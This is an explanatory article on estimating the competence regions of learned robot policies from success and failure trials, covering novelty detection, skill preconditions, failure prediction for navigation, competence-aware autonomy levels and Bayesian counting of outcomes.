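# Learning the competence regions of robot policies from success and failure data

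## What is a competence region, and how does it differ from a declared domain or a novelty check?

The competence region of a robot policy is the set of conditions in which the policy succeeds with at least a chosen probability. A policy is a learned controller. It uses a neural network, trained on demonstrations or by trial and error, to turn camera images and joint readings into movements. Policies rarely work everywhere. One may reliably place a cup on a shelf when the cup starts in the middle of a table, but knock it over when it starts near the edge. Engineers can estimate the competence region from trials they label as successes or failures. A declared domain instead states where the robot ought to work, and a novelty check tests whether a scene looks familiar.

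A simple task called Reacher illustrates the definition. A robot arm has to bring its hand to a given point. Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019), in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained policies for this task on a simulated UR5, a commercial robot arm. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), an algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. In the version with three joints, the policy receives fifteen numbers: the angle, velocity and acceleration of each joint, the position of the goal, and the offset from hand to goal. It returns the joint angles to move to next. A rollout, meaning one run from start to end, lasts at most 100 steps, or two seconds of simulated time, and succeeds if the hand comes within 0.1 metres of the goal.

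Let x stand for whatever varies from one rollout to the next, in this case the position of the goal. The success probability p(x) is the chance that the policy completes the task from x. For a tolerated failure rate ε, the competence region is

{x : p(x) ≥ 1 − ε}.

With ε = 0.1, the region contains every goal that the arm reaches at least nine times in ten. A smaller ε gives a smaller region, and so does a stricter test of success. Requiring the hand to come within 0.01 metres, for example, could remove goals from the region but not add any. For most policies p(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the policy samples its actions at random and physical contact never repeats exactly. A DDPG policy is deterministic, so the outcome for one exact goal should hardly vary, and p(x) makes more sense as the share of goals near x that the arm reaches.

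An overall success rate is the average of p(x) over the conditions the testers chose, so policies with different competence regions can have the same rate. Lewis and colleagues' three-joint policies reached about 40% of goals drawn from the arm's whole workspace. A policy with p(x) = 0.4 everywhere would have that success rate, and its competence region at ε = 0.1 would be empty. A policy that always reaches 40% of the goals and never reaches the rest would have the same rate, but its region would cover 40% of the goals. The rate also depends on which goals are chosen. When the researchers trained and tested new policies only on goals in a box around the robot's base, success fell to about 20%. With a box half a metre away from the base, it rose to nearly 100%.

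### Three ways to state where a robot may work

Engineers can write down the conditions under which they intend a system to operate safely. In automated driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, breaks a written ODD specification into statements, each made of an attribute, a comparison and a value. Shakeri's example specifies that the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and speed stays below 60 km/h. People can read such a list, and software can check each statement against current driving conditions. But the list records the designers' intentions, and a learned policy can fail even when every statement holds, for reasons no designer thought to list. Similarly, Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*,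 note that a person can specify the conditions from which a robot arm's skill should work, but the conditions from which it actually works depend on the robot's capabilities.

A novelty detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data, rather than checking them against a list. It needs no record of success or failure. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) build one from two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The two networks' outputs nearly agree on familiar observations and differ more on new ones, and the size of the difference is the novelty score.

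A policy can succeed in unfamiliar situations and can fail even when test conditions match its training conditions. Römer and colleagues note that a pure novelty detector goes off in any new situation, even one the policy can handle, so their full system raises an alarm only when the policy's proposed actions are also unusually scattered. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish distribution shift, a difference between training and test conditions, from a particular model's "domain of competence". Even without a shift, a model can do badly on rare inputs because its finite training set held too few of them. They add that judging competence requires some measure of performance at test time, which a novelty score does not provide.

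The remaining option is to learn where the policy succeeds. If the policy no longer changes, this can be done by running it from many conditions, recording each outcome, and fitting a model that predicts the outcome from the condition.

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ABot-M0, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The policy first ran on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of forty tasks for a single arm. It then ran, with no further training, on LIBERO-Plus, which contains 10,030 altered versions of those tasks. Each version changes one kind of thing, such as the lighting or the arm's starting pose. Since the policy's training used only standard LIBERO scenes, every altered version is unfamiliar in some respect.

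| | The policy succeeds | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar condition** | Standard LIBERO tasks: 1,935 of 2,000 runs | Standard tasks in the suite of long tasks: 40 of 500 runs |
| **Unfamiliar condition** | Changed lighting: 1,084 of 1,142 runs | Changed starting pose of the robot: 608 of 1,550 runs |

A flawless novelty detector would flag all 10,030 altered versions and none of the standard tasks. But the policy succeeded in 8,027 of the altered versions, about four out of five, and the detector would miss all 65 failures on the standard tasks. As a predictor of failure, it would be wrong in the top right and bottom left cells of the table, and better novelty detection could not fix this because the detector is already flawless.

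A hand-written declaration is wrong wherever its author misjudged the policy. Suppose an engineer thinks lighting and background don't matter, and so allows any variation in them but requires the standard camera, starting pose, object layout, instruction wording and image quality. By Ma and colleagues' counts, this rule would admit 187 failed runs and exclude 5,931 successful ones, including 1,050 with a changed camera view.

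A learned region can in principle get all four cells right, because it is fitted to outcomes. Its errors come from having too few trials, or none, under some conditions. Ma and colleagues ran each altered version once, and a single run cannot distinguish a condition with p(x) = 0.95 from one with p(x) = 0.6, since both will usually produce a success. Where nobody ran any trials, the fitted model extrapolates, and may do so with great confidence. A learned region therefore still needs a novelty check, but one that compares the present condition with those in the trials rather than with the policy's training data.

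### What x can range over

So far x has been a goal position or a type of alteration, but it can be several other things. The choice of x determines what the region can be used for and who can understand it.

Named environment factors are the easiest option to understand. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which introduced the altered tasks, uses seven: camera viewpoint, robot starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. Each tends to make policies fail in a different way. For example, shifted cameras lead to errors in locating objects, while added distractor objects cause confusion over which object is which. Some factors include several kinds of change. According to *DIVA* (2026), the camera factor covers position, orientation and field of view, and the lighting factor covers intensity, direction, colour and shadows.

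Averaged over each factor, ABot-M0 succeeded in 94.9% of runs with changed lighting, 94.1% with changed backgrounds and 90.2% with sensor noise. All three would pass at ε = 0.1, but none of the seven factors would pass at ε = 0.05. The 65.7% average for camera changes almost certainly mixes small shifts that the policy tolerates with large ones that make it fail. A useful region would use the size and direction of the shift as coordinates, so that it could include the camera changes the policy tolerates and exclude the rest.

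Starting states are more specific. They describe where the target object lies or how the arm is posed when the run begins. Before any policy exists, *ComManip* (2026) selects a small "comfortable" region of target positions, gathers all the demonstrations there, and trains the policy on them. When the robot later meets a target outside the region, it moves its base by a fixed step, estimates the target's position in the image again, and repeats until the target falls inside. This region is chosen in advance and the policy is then trained to work inside it, so the region is closer to a declared domain than to one learned from failures.

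When x is a mid-task state, p(x) is the probability that the policy finishes the task from that state, and it can rise and fall during a single rollout. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) estimates this probability directly by having the VLA policy π0.5 continue the task M times from a saved simulator state. If K of the attempts succeed, the estimate is K/M. The resulting data set contains 5,055 such states. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) obtains the same quantity from a value function, a learned score of how promising a state is. The score equals the probability of reaching a goal state before a failure state if the future depends only on the current state and the run ends at the first goal or failure.

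Finally, x can be the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes from an observation. Römer and colleagues compute their novelty score on these features instead of on raw images because, they argue, anomalies in the features are more indicative of failure. A model of success can take the same features as input.

A warehouse manager can check the lamps and the camera mount against a region drawn over named factors. A region over mid-task states needs an engineer with a simulator, or at least someone who knows what the joint angles mean. Nobody can inspect a boundary in a space of unnamed network features and judge whether it is sensible; people can only test how well it predicts. Legibility has a price, though, because named factors leave things out. Write u for everything that affects the outcome but has no name on the list, such as a slippery table or a worn gripper. Then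 the measured p(x) is really an average,

p(x) = E[p(x, u) | x],

taken over the values of u that happened to occur in the trials. If the trials used new grippers and the warehouse has old ones, p(x) changes while every named factor stays the same. Internal features may pick up some of what is missing, as long as it shows up in the camera image.

### A region belongs to a policy

Lewis and colleagues found evidence that the difficulty of a condition depends on the policy as well as the task. They took two trained policies from separate DDPG runs on the three-joint Reacher task. Both runs used the same settings, and each policy had a success rate of about 40%. They sampled 10,000 random goals, ran the policies on them, divided the workspace into a coarse grid, and computed the success rate in each cell. The published maps show one horizontal slice, between 0.7 and 0.8 metres in height. In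 each map some cells come close to 100%, but the two policies succeed in clearly different parts of the slice. Lewis and colleagues suspect that small biases early in training may strongly influence where a policy ends up working.

This comparison covers only two policies in one slice of a simulated workspace, it was judged by eye, and DDPG is an old algorithm. It still shows that the task alone doesn't determine a competence region, because two runs of the same algorithm on the same task produced different regions.

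Large current policies can likewise have nearly the same average success rate but differ widely on individual tasks. Ma and colleagues trained two versions of ABot-M0 on fifty two-armed tasks, one using the pretrained vision-language model Qwen3-VL and the other using Qwen3.5, each with about four billion parameters. Averaged over all tasks in both tidy and randomised scenes, the two versions succeeded 85.52% and 85.50% of the time. In tidy scenes, however, the Qwen3-VL version rang a bell in 57 of 100 attempts, against 15 for the Qwen3.5 version. It moved a stapler onto a pad 47 times against 72, and opened a microwave 89 times against 73. In randomised scenes, the bell and stapler gaps remained wide (58 against 28, and 49 against 77), while the microwave gap shrank to 86 against 79. Each version was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the pretrained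 model and how much from chance in training. Whatever the cause, a map of where one version works is a poor guide for deploying the other.

Shakeri ties a written operational design domain (ODD) to one specific vehicle system and holds that it changes whenever the system's sensors or design change. Retraining a learned policy changes its design, even if the hardware and code stay the same.

### Initiation sets and skill preconditions

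The idea of a competence region is older than current robot policies. Planning programs from the early 1970s gave each action preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can work. Experts usually wrote these by hand. In 1999 Sutton and colleagues introduced options to reinforcement learning. An option is a skill with a policy, a termination condition that determines when the skill stops, and an initiation set, which is the set of states from which it may start. The initiation set keeps a robot from considering skills that make no sense in its current state.

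*Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) defines an option's initiation set as the states from which its policy reaches its subgoal with probability above a threshold T. With T = 1 − ε, this set is the competence region, except for how the two definitions treat states exactly at the threshold. The paper also relates initiation sets to concepts in other fields, such as regions of attraction in control theory, which are the states from which a controller is provably stable. Such proofs require known dynamics, which a robot working from camera images seldom has.

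For a long time, most researchers paid little attention to the initiation set. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that work on options often assumes a skill can start anywhere. *LISPR* (Graves, Jin and Luo, 2020) made the same criticism and proposed a remedy that works for any fixed policy, including one whose internals are hidden. The method learns to predict how well the fixed policy will do in a new task, and lets the policy act only where the prediction meets a threshold. The prediction is a discounted sum of rewards, so it can be interpreted as a probability only if the designer chooses rewards that make it one.

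Research on robot arms developed much the same idea under the name of skill preconditions. Kroemer and colleagues describe how a robot can learn them from experience. States from which the skill achieved its intended result are positive examples, all others are negative, and a probabilistic classifier learns to separate them. The preconditions are often written as statements such as Grasped(KnifeA, RHand), each with its own classifier that decides from sensor data whether the statement is true. This was an early attempt to make a competence region both learned and readable.

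An initiation set helps a planner choose its next skill, and a mistake often only wastes an attempt. But people who use a competence region to decide where a robot may work unsupervised need to know how often it includes situations where the robot would fail, and how often it excludes situations where the robot would succeed.

### Measuring the errors

Any of these methods can act as an alarm that goes off when the robot is about to work outside its limits. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failing runs that do not. On Ma and colleagues' two test sets combined, the flawless novelty detector would have a false-alarm rate of 81% (8,027 of 9,962 successes) and a miss rate of 3% (65 of 2,068 failures).

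Those percentages depend heavily on the mix of tests. With the same detector, policy and success rates but ten times as many standard runs, the false-alarm rate would drop to 29% and the miss rate would rise to 25%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test conditions. Even a correct region can produce misses, because at ε = 0.1 up to one run in ten may fail at any point inside it.

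Many methods produce a risk score instead of a plain alarm, and moving the alarm threshold trades false alarms against misses. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run scores as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Suppose two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failing run has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

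AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 0.83, but anyone who read the new scores as probabilities would expect hardly any failures. The new scores lack calibration. If scores are calibrated, about 20 in 100 runs with a predicted failure risk of 20% should fail. A competence region depends directly on calibration because its boundary is defined by the value of p(x).

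In this field, "calibration" can also mean setting an alarm threshold on held-out runs to meet a target error rate. Römer and colleagues calibrate in this sense using only successful rollouts, so they can bound the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. Either kind of calibration can fail when conditions change. Sinha and colleagues warn that confidence measures are hard to keep calibrated under distribution shift, and that classification networks often assign high confidence to wrong predictions on inputs unlike their training data.

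## How did robots come to predict their own failures and plan around them?

Before large learned policies, most mobile robots ran a chain of separate programs. One turned camera images into a map of nearby obstacles, another chose a path through the map, and a third steered. A wrong map could cause a crash even when the other programs worked, so researchers began by predicting errors in perception. Later they predicted failures of whole tasks, and robots used the predictions to choose routes, ask for help and decide what to practise.

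### Predicting errors from the camera image

Many vision systems estimate their own uncertainty, but the flaw that makes an answer wrong can make the uncertainty estimate wrong too. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to predict from the raw camera images when the vision system would fail. The second model doesn't use the vision system's output, so it can work with any vision system and warn of a failure before that system finishes computing. Recent failure predictors for VLA policies apply the same idea, but predict failure from the policy's internal features.

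The test case was a small drone flying through dense forest with one forward-facing camera. Its vision system estimated distances by comparing successive frames, and its planner chose among 78 candidate paths, each five metres long. For training, the researchers also mounted a stereo camera, which has two lenses a fixed distance apart and measures depth more reliably. They ran the planner on each scene once with each source of depth and treated the stereo result as the truth. Each image's label was the fraction of candidate paths that the single-camera system correctly judged to be clear or blocked. The researchers did not have to label images by hand, and depth errors that made no difference to any path did not affect the label.

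The researchers collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and trained on 50,000 of them. They kept consecutive frames together when they split the data, because neighbouring frames look almost identical, so a random split would have made the test too easy. One neural network processed still frames, another processed the motion between frames, and a linear model combined their features into a failure score between 0 and 1. Whenever the score passed 0.5, the drone left its planned path and spent three seconds moving without rotating, to get better images.

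Daftry and colleagues discarded the recorded images with the worst scores and measured the depth error on the rest. This reduced the error more than discarding images for which the vision system's own uncertainty estimate was high. When they repeated the test with two other depth estimators, the second model still worked well for the least accurate one, whose own confidence was hardly better than chance. In the forest, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before its pilot had to step in, much farther than in the comparison flights without introspection. The gain was larger where the trees were closer together.

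The flights provide less evidence about false alarms, because the drone carried no source of true depth and nobody could check which alarms were correct. Some alarms came from overexposed images or fast rotation, which do confuse a single-camera system. Others came from open ground, which was absent from the training data and has few trees to hit. There, the second model may have been partly detecting unfamiliar scenes. Each false alarm delayed the drone by only three seconds, so false alarms would hardly have affected the distance flown.

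Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, turned the idea into a general theory. They write the output of a perception program as

x̂ = x ⊕ δx, with δx drawn from D(z, y),

where x is the true value, such as the distance to a wall, and δx is the error. The symbol ⊕ is a form of addition that also covers quantities such as rotations. The error distribution D depends on the raw sensor data z and on earlier estimates y from the robot's other programs. The second model learns D, so a planner can find out whether the distance is likely to be wrong by three centimetres or three metres.

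Rabiee and Biswas class the drone work as yes-or-no failure prediction. This is slightly unfair because its training label was a fraction, though the fraction doesn't give the size of an error either. The bigger change in their own work is that the robot keeps learning after deployment. It labels its own data by checking whether different sensors agree and whether successive estimates are consistent. They applied this to stereo depth and to visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot builds a map from camera images while working out where it is on the map. However, if a glass door causes the same error in two sensors, their readings agree and the robot doesn't label the error.

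### From perception errors to failed journeys

Many perception errors are harmless, such as misjudging the distance to a ceiling light, so a robot planning a route needs the chance that the journey will fail, not just the chance of a perception error. The simplest way to estimate this is to count past failures in each corridor. But then the robot has to fail in a corridor before it can learn to avoid it, and the counts are useless in another building.

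Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, proposed a method, CPIP, that can predict failures in places the robot has never visited. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for part of the work. Training a single network to go straight from images to failures would take many examples of failures, which are rare and expensive. CPIP splits the problem in two:

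p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | e) p(e | z) de,

where f is a type of failure, z is the camera image, and e stands for features of the image that are linked to perception errors.

In the first stage, a network takes small patches of the image and predicts whether the robot's stereo system will get the depth wrong in each one. A separate depth camera, needed only occasionally, supplies the labels. Depth errors are far more common than crashes, so training data is plentiful. The network doesn't receive the robot's location, so what it learns about blank walls in one building can carry over to another.

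The second stage learns which perception errors lead to failed journeys. During training runs, a human operator signals each failure, and the patches from a fixed period just before it become the training examples. One network receives all the suspect patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out so that it can't memorise the surroundings. A second network receives the patches one at a time. CPIP accepts a prediction only if both networks find evidence of the same type of failure. The two types are catastrophic failures, such as collisions, which end the task, and non-catastrophic failures, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there, which need outside help.

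The robot's map consists of places joined by segments, each with an expected travel time and a failure probability. In a new building, every segment starts with the same low failure probability. The robot then updates it with Bayes' rule, written in log odds, l = log(p / (1 − p)):

l_t = log[ p(f | z_t) / (1 − p(f | z_t)) ] + l_{t−1} − l_0.

The first term is the new evidence, l_{t−1} is the previous estimate, and subtracting the starting value l_0 avoids counting it again with every observation. Suppose the starting probability is 1% and the networks twice output 30% for the same segment. The first output raises the estimate to 30%, and the second raises it to about 95%, because both outputs are far above the starting value. The formula treats the two observations as independent evidence, which is doubtful if both show the same glass door from the same angle. If the robot fails on a segment,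 a fixed probability replaces the networks' output.

Finally, the robot chooses a route by solving a stochastic shortest path problem, which means finding the moves with the lowest expected total time when some moves may fail. Suppose one corridor takes 60 seconds but has a 10% chance of a failure that takes 300 seconds to fix, for an expected time of 90 seconds. Another corridor takes 80 seconds and has a 1% chance of the same failure, for an expected time of 83 seconds, so the robot takes the second corridor. It replans whenever new observations change the probabilities.

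Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with an existing method that counts past failures on each segment. They used a simulated car in a town, a wheeled robot in an indoor maze, and the same robot on an entire floor of a building. All three environments were new to the robots. The failure counts below are calculated from the published numbers and percentages of avoided failures.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with CPIP | Completed with counting | Failures with CPIP | Failures with counting |
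|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% | 3 | 17 |
| Real maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 0 | 4 |
| Real building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 | 4 |

The paper reports that navigation failures fell by more than 80%, which matches the drop from 17 to 3 in the simulated town. Caution added little travel time. In the maze, CPIP's journeys took 4% longer than those of a planner given the true failure probabilities, compared with 22% longer for the counting method.

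The comparison gives CPIP an advantage, since the counting method starts with no data and can learn only by failing. The gap should narrow over months in one building. The obstacles that caused trouble were also mostly blank or reflective surfaces, which spoil stereo depth. CPIP could not foresee a failure from a slipping wheel, because slipping does not show up in the depth errors. Even for the failures it targets, the predictor identified each type only a little over 70% of the time in the simulated town, and most of its mistakes involved obstacles that looked unlike those in training.

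The evidence for splitting the problem in two is stronger. A single network trained to predict failures directly from whole images did about as well as CPIP in the training town but much worse in the new one.

### Deciding how much help to ask for

In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) described a robot that can rely on a human helper. The robot chooses both an action and a level of autonomy for it. At the lowest level, a person performs the action. At the next, the robot must get a person's approval before acting. Above that, the robot acts while a person stands ready to override it, and at the highest level it acts unsupervised.

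The person's responses serve as labels. From approvals, refusals, overrides and the absence of an override, the robot estimates how the person will respond to each action in each situation. All these responses arise from help the robot would need anyway, so the person does no extra labelling. Basich and colleagues then define competence as the cheapest level of autonomy,

χ(s, a) = argmin_l q(s, (a, l); λ_H),

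where s is the situation, a the action and l the level. The function q gives the expected total cost of finishing the task, including the person's time and effort, and λ_H is the true probability of each human response.

This differs a great deal from a success probability. For one driving simulation, the later paper *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) sets the human cost of driving manually at 10, of supervising at 1, and of an override at 10. If the person overrides a manoeuvre with probability r, supervised driving costs 1 + 10r, which is less than 10 whenever r is below 0.9. The car would therefore attempt a manoeuvre that the person stops eight times in ten instead of letting the person drive from the start, although no useful competence region would include that manoeuvre. Basich and colleagues chose their definition partly to avoid an arbitrary threshold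 on performance, but the costs are just as arbitrary and harder to notice.

A robot that sets its own level of autonomy could be dangerous, so it needs the person's permission before it tries a level that is not yet allowed. The 2020 paper proves that, under this rule, the robot eventually uses the optimal level in every situation. After enough responses, the robot's estimates approach the person's true response rates, so it can calculate the optimal level. Meanwhile, it keeps asking to try neighbouring levels, so it will reach the optimal one if the person allows every level along the way.

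The proof assumes that the robot keeps encountering every situation, and that the person's responses are mostly consistent and follow fixed probabilities. It also implicitly assumes that the person is a good judge of the robot's abilities. If a supervisor wrongly thinks the robot can't open doors and keeps refusing to let it, the robot will learn from those refusals that it should never open them.

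The experiments in the 2020 paper used simulated people. A delivery robot crossed a campus with busy crossings and coloured doors, where the meaning of each colour changed from building to building. On its first delivery, it requested approval for 46% of its actions. After 150 deliveries on the same route, it requested none, acted unsupervised 87.5% of the time, and left the rest to a person. By then, it had received about 275 human responses and was using the most efficient level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still encounter. With random routes, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to do nearly as well across the whole campus. In another experiment, a simulated car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It found the most efficient level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 responses.

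These scores measure agreement with a simulated person's rules. They don't show that the rules were safe, or that real people behave so regularly. In the 2022 paper, the method needed twice as many responses from a simulated person who was right 80% of the time as from one who was right 90% of the time.

Real people also react to things the robot has no record of. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and has no way to tell the two kinds apart. A person who approves only the push doors will seem to answer at random. The door type is one of the unnamed factors, u, that p(x) averages over. In 2022, Basich and colleagues addressed this problem with a system that looks for situations where the person's response stays unpredictable even after plenty of data. The system then tries out features that it can sense but has not been using, such as whether another car is waiting behind,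 and keeps those that best predict held-out responses. In the obstacle-passing simulation, the car reached the most efficient level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it visited, with fewer than 50 responses from each of three simulated passengers. Without the extra features, it learned to hand over control in many situations it could have managed.

The 2022 paper also includes a small amount of data from a real prototype car with two safety drivers. The same features correlated quite differently with each driver's overrides, so a model of one driver would fit the other badly. Basich and colleagues write that no feature had a correlation stronger than 0.4, but their table lists a correlation of −0.55 for the second driver. They still seem right that the features explain overrides poorly, since even that correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation.

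Current systems can hand over to a reasoning model instead of a person, but the question of what help costs remains.

### Simulating the task first

A robot can also estimate its chances by simulating the task before it starts. In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, Frasca and Scheutz (2022) tested this on a wheeled robot with one arm. It had to collect screws, gears and gearbox parts from tables around a small arena, put them in a tray and deliver the tray. Each action, such as picking up a part, had written preconditions and success conditions. The robot recorded how often each action succeeded when its preconditions held, and how long it took.

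If the actions are independent, the chance of completing a sequence is the product of their success rates. Assembling the tray takes six fetches and a delivery. If each succeeded 95% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 70% of the time. Frasca and Scheutz simulate the sequence instead of multiplying, because the effects of a mistake can be delayed. If the tray slips out of the gripper, the robot can still drive to the next table, and the task fails only when the robot tries to put the tray down. Simulation also gives the most likely point of failure and the expected duration, which the robot can report along with the chance of success to a person who asks.

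The robot practised by attempting to fetch each object 25 times and to assemble a full tray 25 times. The researchers then compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real ones. For fetching a large gear, the simulation correctly predicted that the pick-up was the step most likely to fail, and its success estimate was close to the real rate. But 15 runs are too few for a precise check, because at a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate would typically be off by about ten percentage points. For the full assembly, the predicted durations matched the real ones much less well. The real robot also failed to deliver the tray when its software couldn't find a way to move the arm, which the researchers had not expected. A simulation built from past outcomes can only reproduce kinds of failure that someone has recorded or written in.

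A forecast made beforehand also becomes outdated when the surroundings change, and constantly repeating the simulation takes a lot of computation. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, by researchers in Colorado and North Carolina, describes a test that takes little computation and determines when to repeat it. The robot compares its measured position with the position its simulator predicted and computes a surprise index, which is the total predicted probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. With a normal distribution, a position two standard deviations from the prediction has an index of about 0.05. If the index for any coordinate falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs ten new simulations that start from its current position and include any obstacles it has just discovered. It then reports a new confidence that it will finish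 within a time limit.

This is a sensible use for a novelty check, because surprise only prompts a new estimate of success, which may be higher than the old one, and doesn't count as failure. In tests with a real wheeled robot, the index fell clearly when the robot drove over sandbags missing from its simulator or met an unexpected cardboard box. It stayed higher when the simulator included the sandbags.

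The test took about 0.003 seconds in the simulated trials, while a new set of simulations took 46 seconds. A higher threshold triggered more simulations and made the forecasts more accurate. But the researchers measured accuracy against a robot that repeated the simulations at every step, so their results show how much accuracy is lost by simulating less often, not whether the forecasts came true. They also excluded the 46-second pause from the driving time, though it is long for a task with a 60-second limit.

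### One number per skill

Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used competence to decide what a robot should practise in its free time. Their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm, had a library of skills such as picking, placing and sweeping. The skills' controllers were fixed, but practice improved the choice of settings, such as where to grasp an object or how fast to sweep. Each skill had a single competence,

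c = E[ J(X_{t+1}) | I(X_t) ],

where I checks whether the skill may start in the current state X_t, and J checks whether it has succeeded afterwards. A robot that picks a ball up from the floor in 80% of attempts has a competence of 0.8 for that skill. The chance that a plan works the first time is the product of its skills' competences. Giving each skill a cost of −log c turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary planner can find the most reliable plan by looking for the cheapest one.

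A robot that always practises its worst skill can waste all its time on one that practice can't improve. In one test, the robot had to leave a ball on a slanted table. Placing the ball there directly always fails because it rolls off. The solution is to put down a ring first and place the ball inside it. Kumar and colleagues' method therefore estimates each skill's current competence, predicts how much one more attempt would improve it, and calculates the effect on the tasks that people set. Suppose a task needs two skills with competences of 0.5 and 0.9, so it succeeds 45% of the time. If practice would raise the first to 0.52 or the second to 0.95, the robot should practise the second, even though it is already better, because the task would then succeed 47.5% of the time instead of 46.8%.

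In three simulated environments, this method learned from fewer attempts than the seven alternatives. On the real robot, success at the ball task rose from 0 to 80% after 240 skill executions, and success at tidying toys into a bin rose from 53% to 93% after 120 executions. Each training run took one to three hours, and each percentage comes from 15 test tasks. The alternatives were not tested on the real robot, so the evidence that this method outperforms them comes only from simulation.

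The method assumes that a skill is equally likely to succeed from every state in which it may start. Kumar and colleagues call this a strong assumption and give the counterexample that the way a robot holds an object can affect whether it places the object successfully. If the assumption is wrong, a robot that uses the method to choose what to practise wastes some time. The error matters much more for drawing a competence region, because a single average success rate can't show which starting states the skill works from.

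### What a person could inspect

An inspector could get a partial map of a robot's competence from some of these systems, and CPIP comes closest. The inspector could colour in every corridor where the estimated chance of failure is below ε and check the result against a floor plan. But the map would cover only one building and change as the robot drove around, and it wouldn't show whether glass, carpet or lighting made a corridor risky. The drone's failure score is harder to use because an inspector can test it on any image but can't list the images that would pass.

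Basich and colleagues' system uses named situations that people can read, and it learns how often a person overrides the robot in each. An inspector could select those with an override rate below ε. That selection would still reflect what people tolerate, since some of the simulated passengers took over from a safely driven car when another car was waiting behind it. Frasca and Scheutz's actions and Kumar and colleagues' skills also have readable starting conditions, but people wrote these by hand. The robots learned mostly how often each action or skill succeeded once its conditions held.

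These systems estimate how well each option is likely to turn out, which is all a planner needs. None of the papers maps a robot's competence region or checks the boundary by running trials on both sides of it.

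## How is a policy's success region estimated from trials?

The most direct way to estimate p(x), the chance that a policy succeeds from condition x, is to run the policy from x many times and take the fraction of runs that succeed. Doing this for every condition a robot might meet would take too long, so most methods also use each trial to estimate p for similar conditions, and choose the next trial where it should be most informative.

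### Counting successes

If K of M runs from one condition succeed, the simple estimate K/M can be far too confident, since a single success gives 100%. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of p is before any trial. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, then after the trials p follows the distribution

Beta(K + 1, M − K + 1),

whose mean is (K + 1)/(M + 2). After one success in one run, the mean is 67%, and the probability that p is at least 0.9 is only 19%. After 19 successes in 20 runs, the mean is 91% and that probability is still only 64%.

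Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two policies that fold a T-shirt with two arms. They ran each policy five times from each of five starting arrangements, and the policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time overall. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the policies had started from different mixes of arrangements, one could easily have looked much better than the other by luck. Even five successes in five trials leave a 53% chance that the success probability p is below 0.9.

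A simulator can restore a saved state exactly, but on a real robot a person has to put everything back and can match only what they notice. After their lab was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one policy from four of the same arrangements. It failed all 8 runs, although it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. This is very unlikely to be chance, so something outside the recorded conditions had probably changed. Pooling the two batches gives 13 successes in 28 runs, which is not a good estimate of the policy's success rate either before or after the reorganisation.

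People can also disagree about what happened. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of them called this a failure and the third called it a success. If evaluators mislabel a share e of runs, equally often in both directions, the measured success rate is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If 5% of outcomes are mislabelled (e = 5%), a condition with a true success rate of 97% has a measured rate of about 92% and drops out of the competence region at ε = 0.05. Running more trials doesn't help, because the same share of them will be mislabelled. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs the behaviour write detailed success criteria in advance and that someone else judge the trials, to expose any vague wording in the criteria.

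Labeling a whole run only as a success or failure also discards information. One pancake-flipping policy completed the task in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake in all 23. It usually failed at the next step, lifting the pancake off the surface, which it did in only 5 runs. With a label for each step, an engineer could estimate a separate success region for flipping, which might be quite large.

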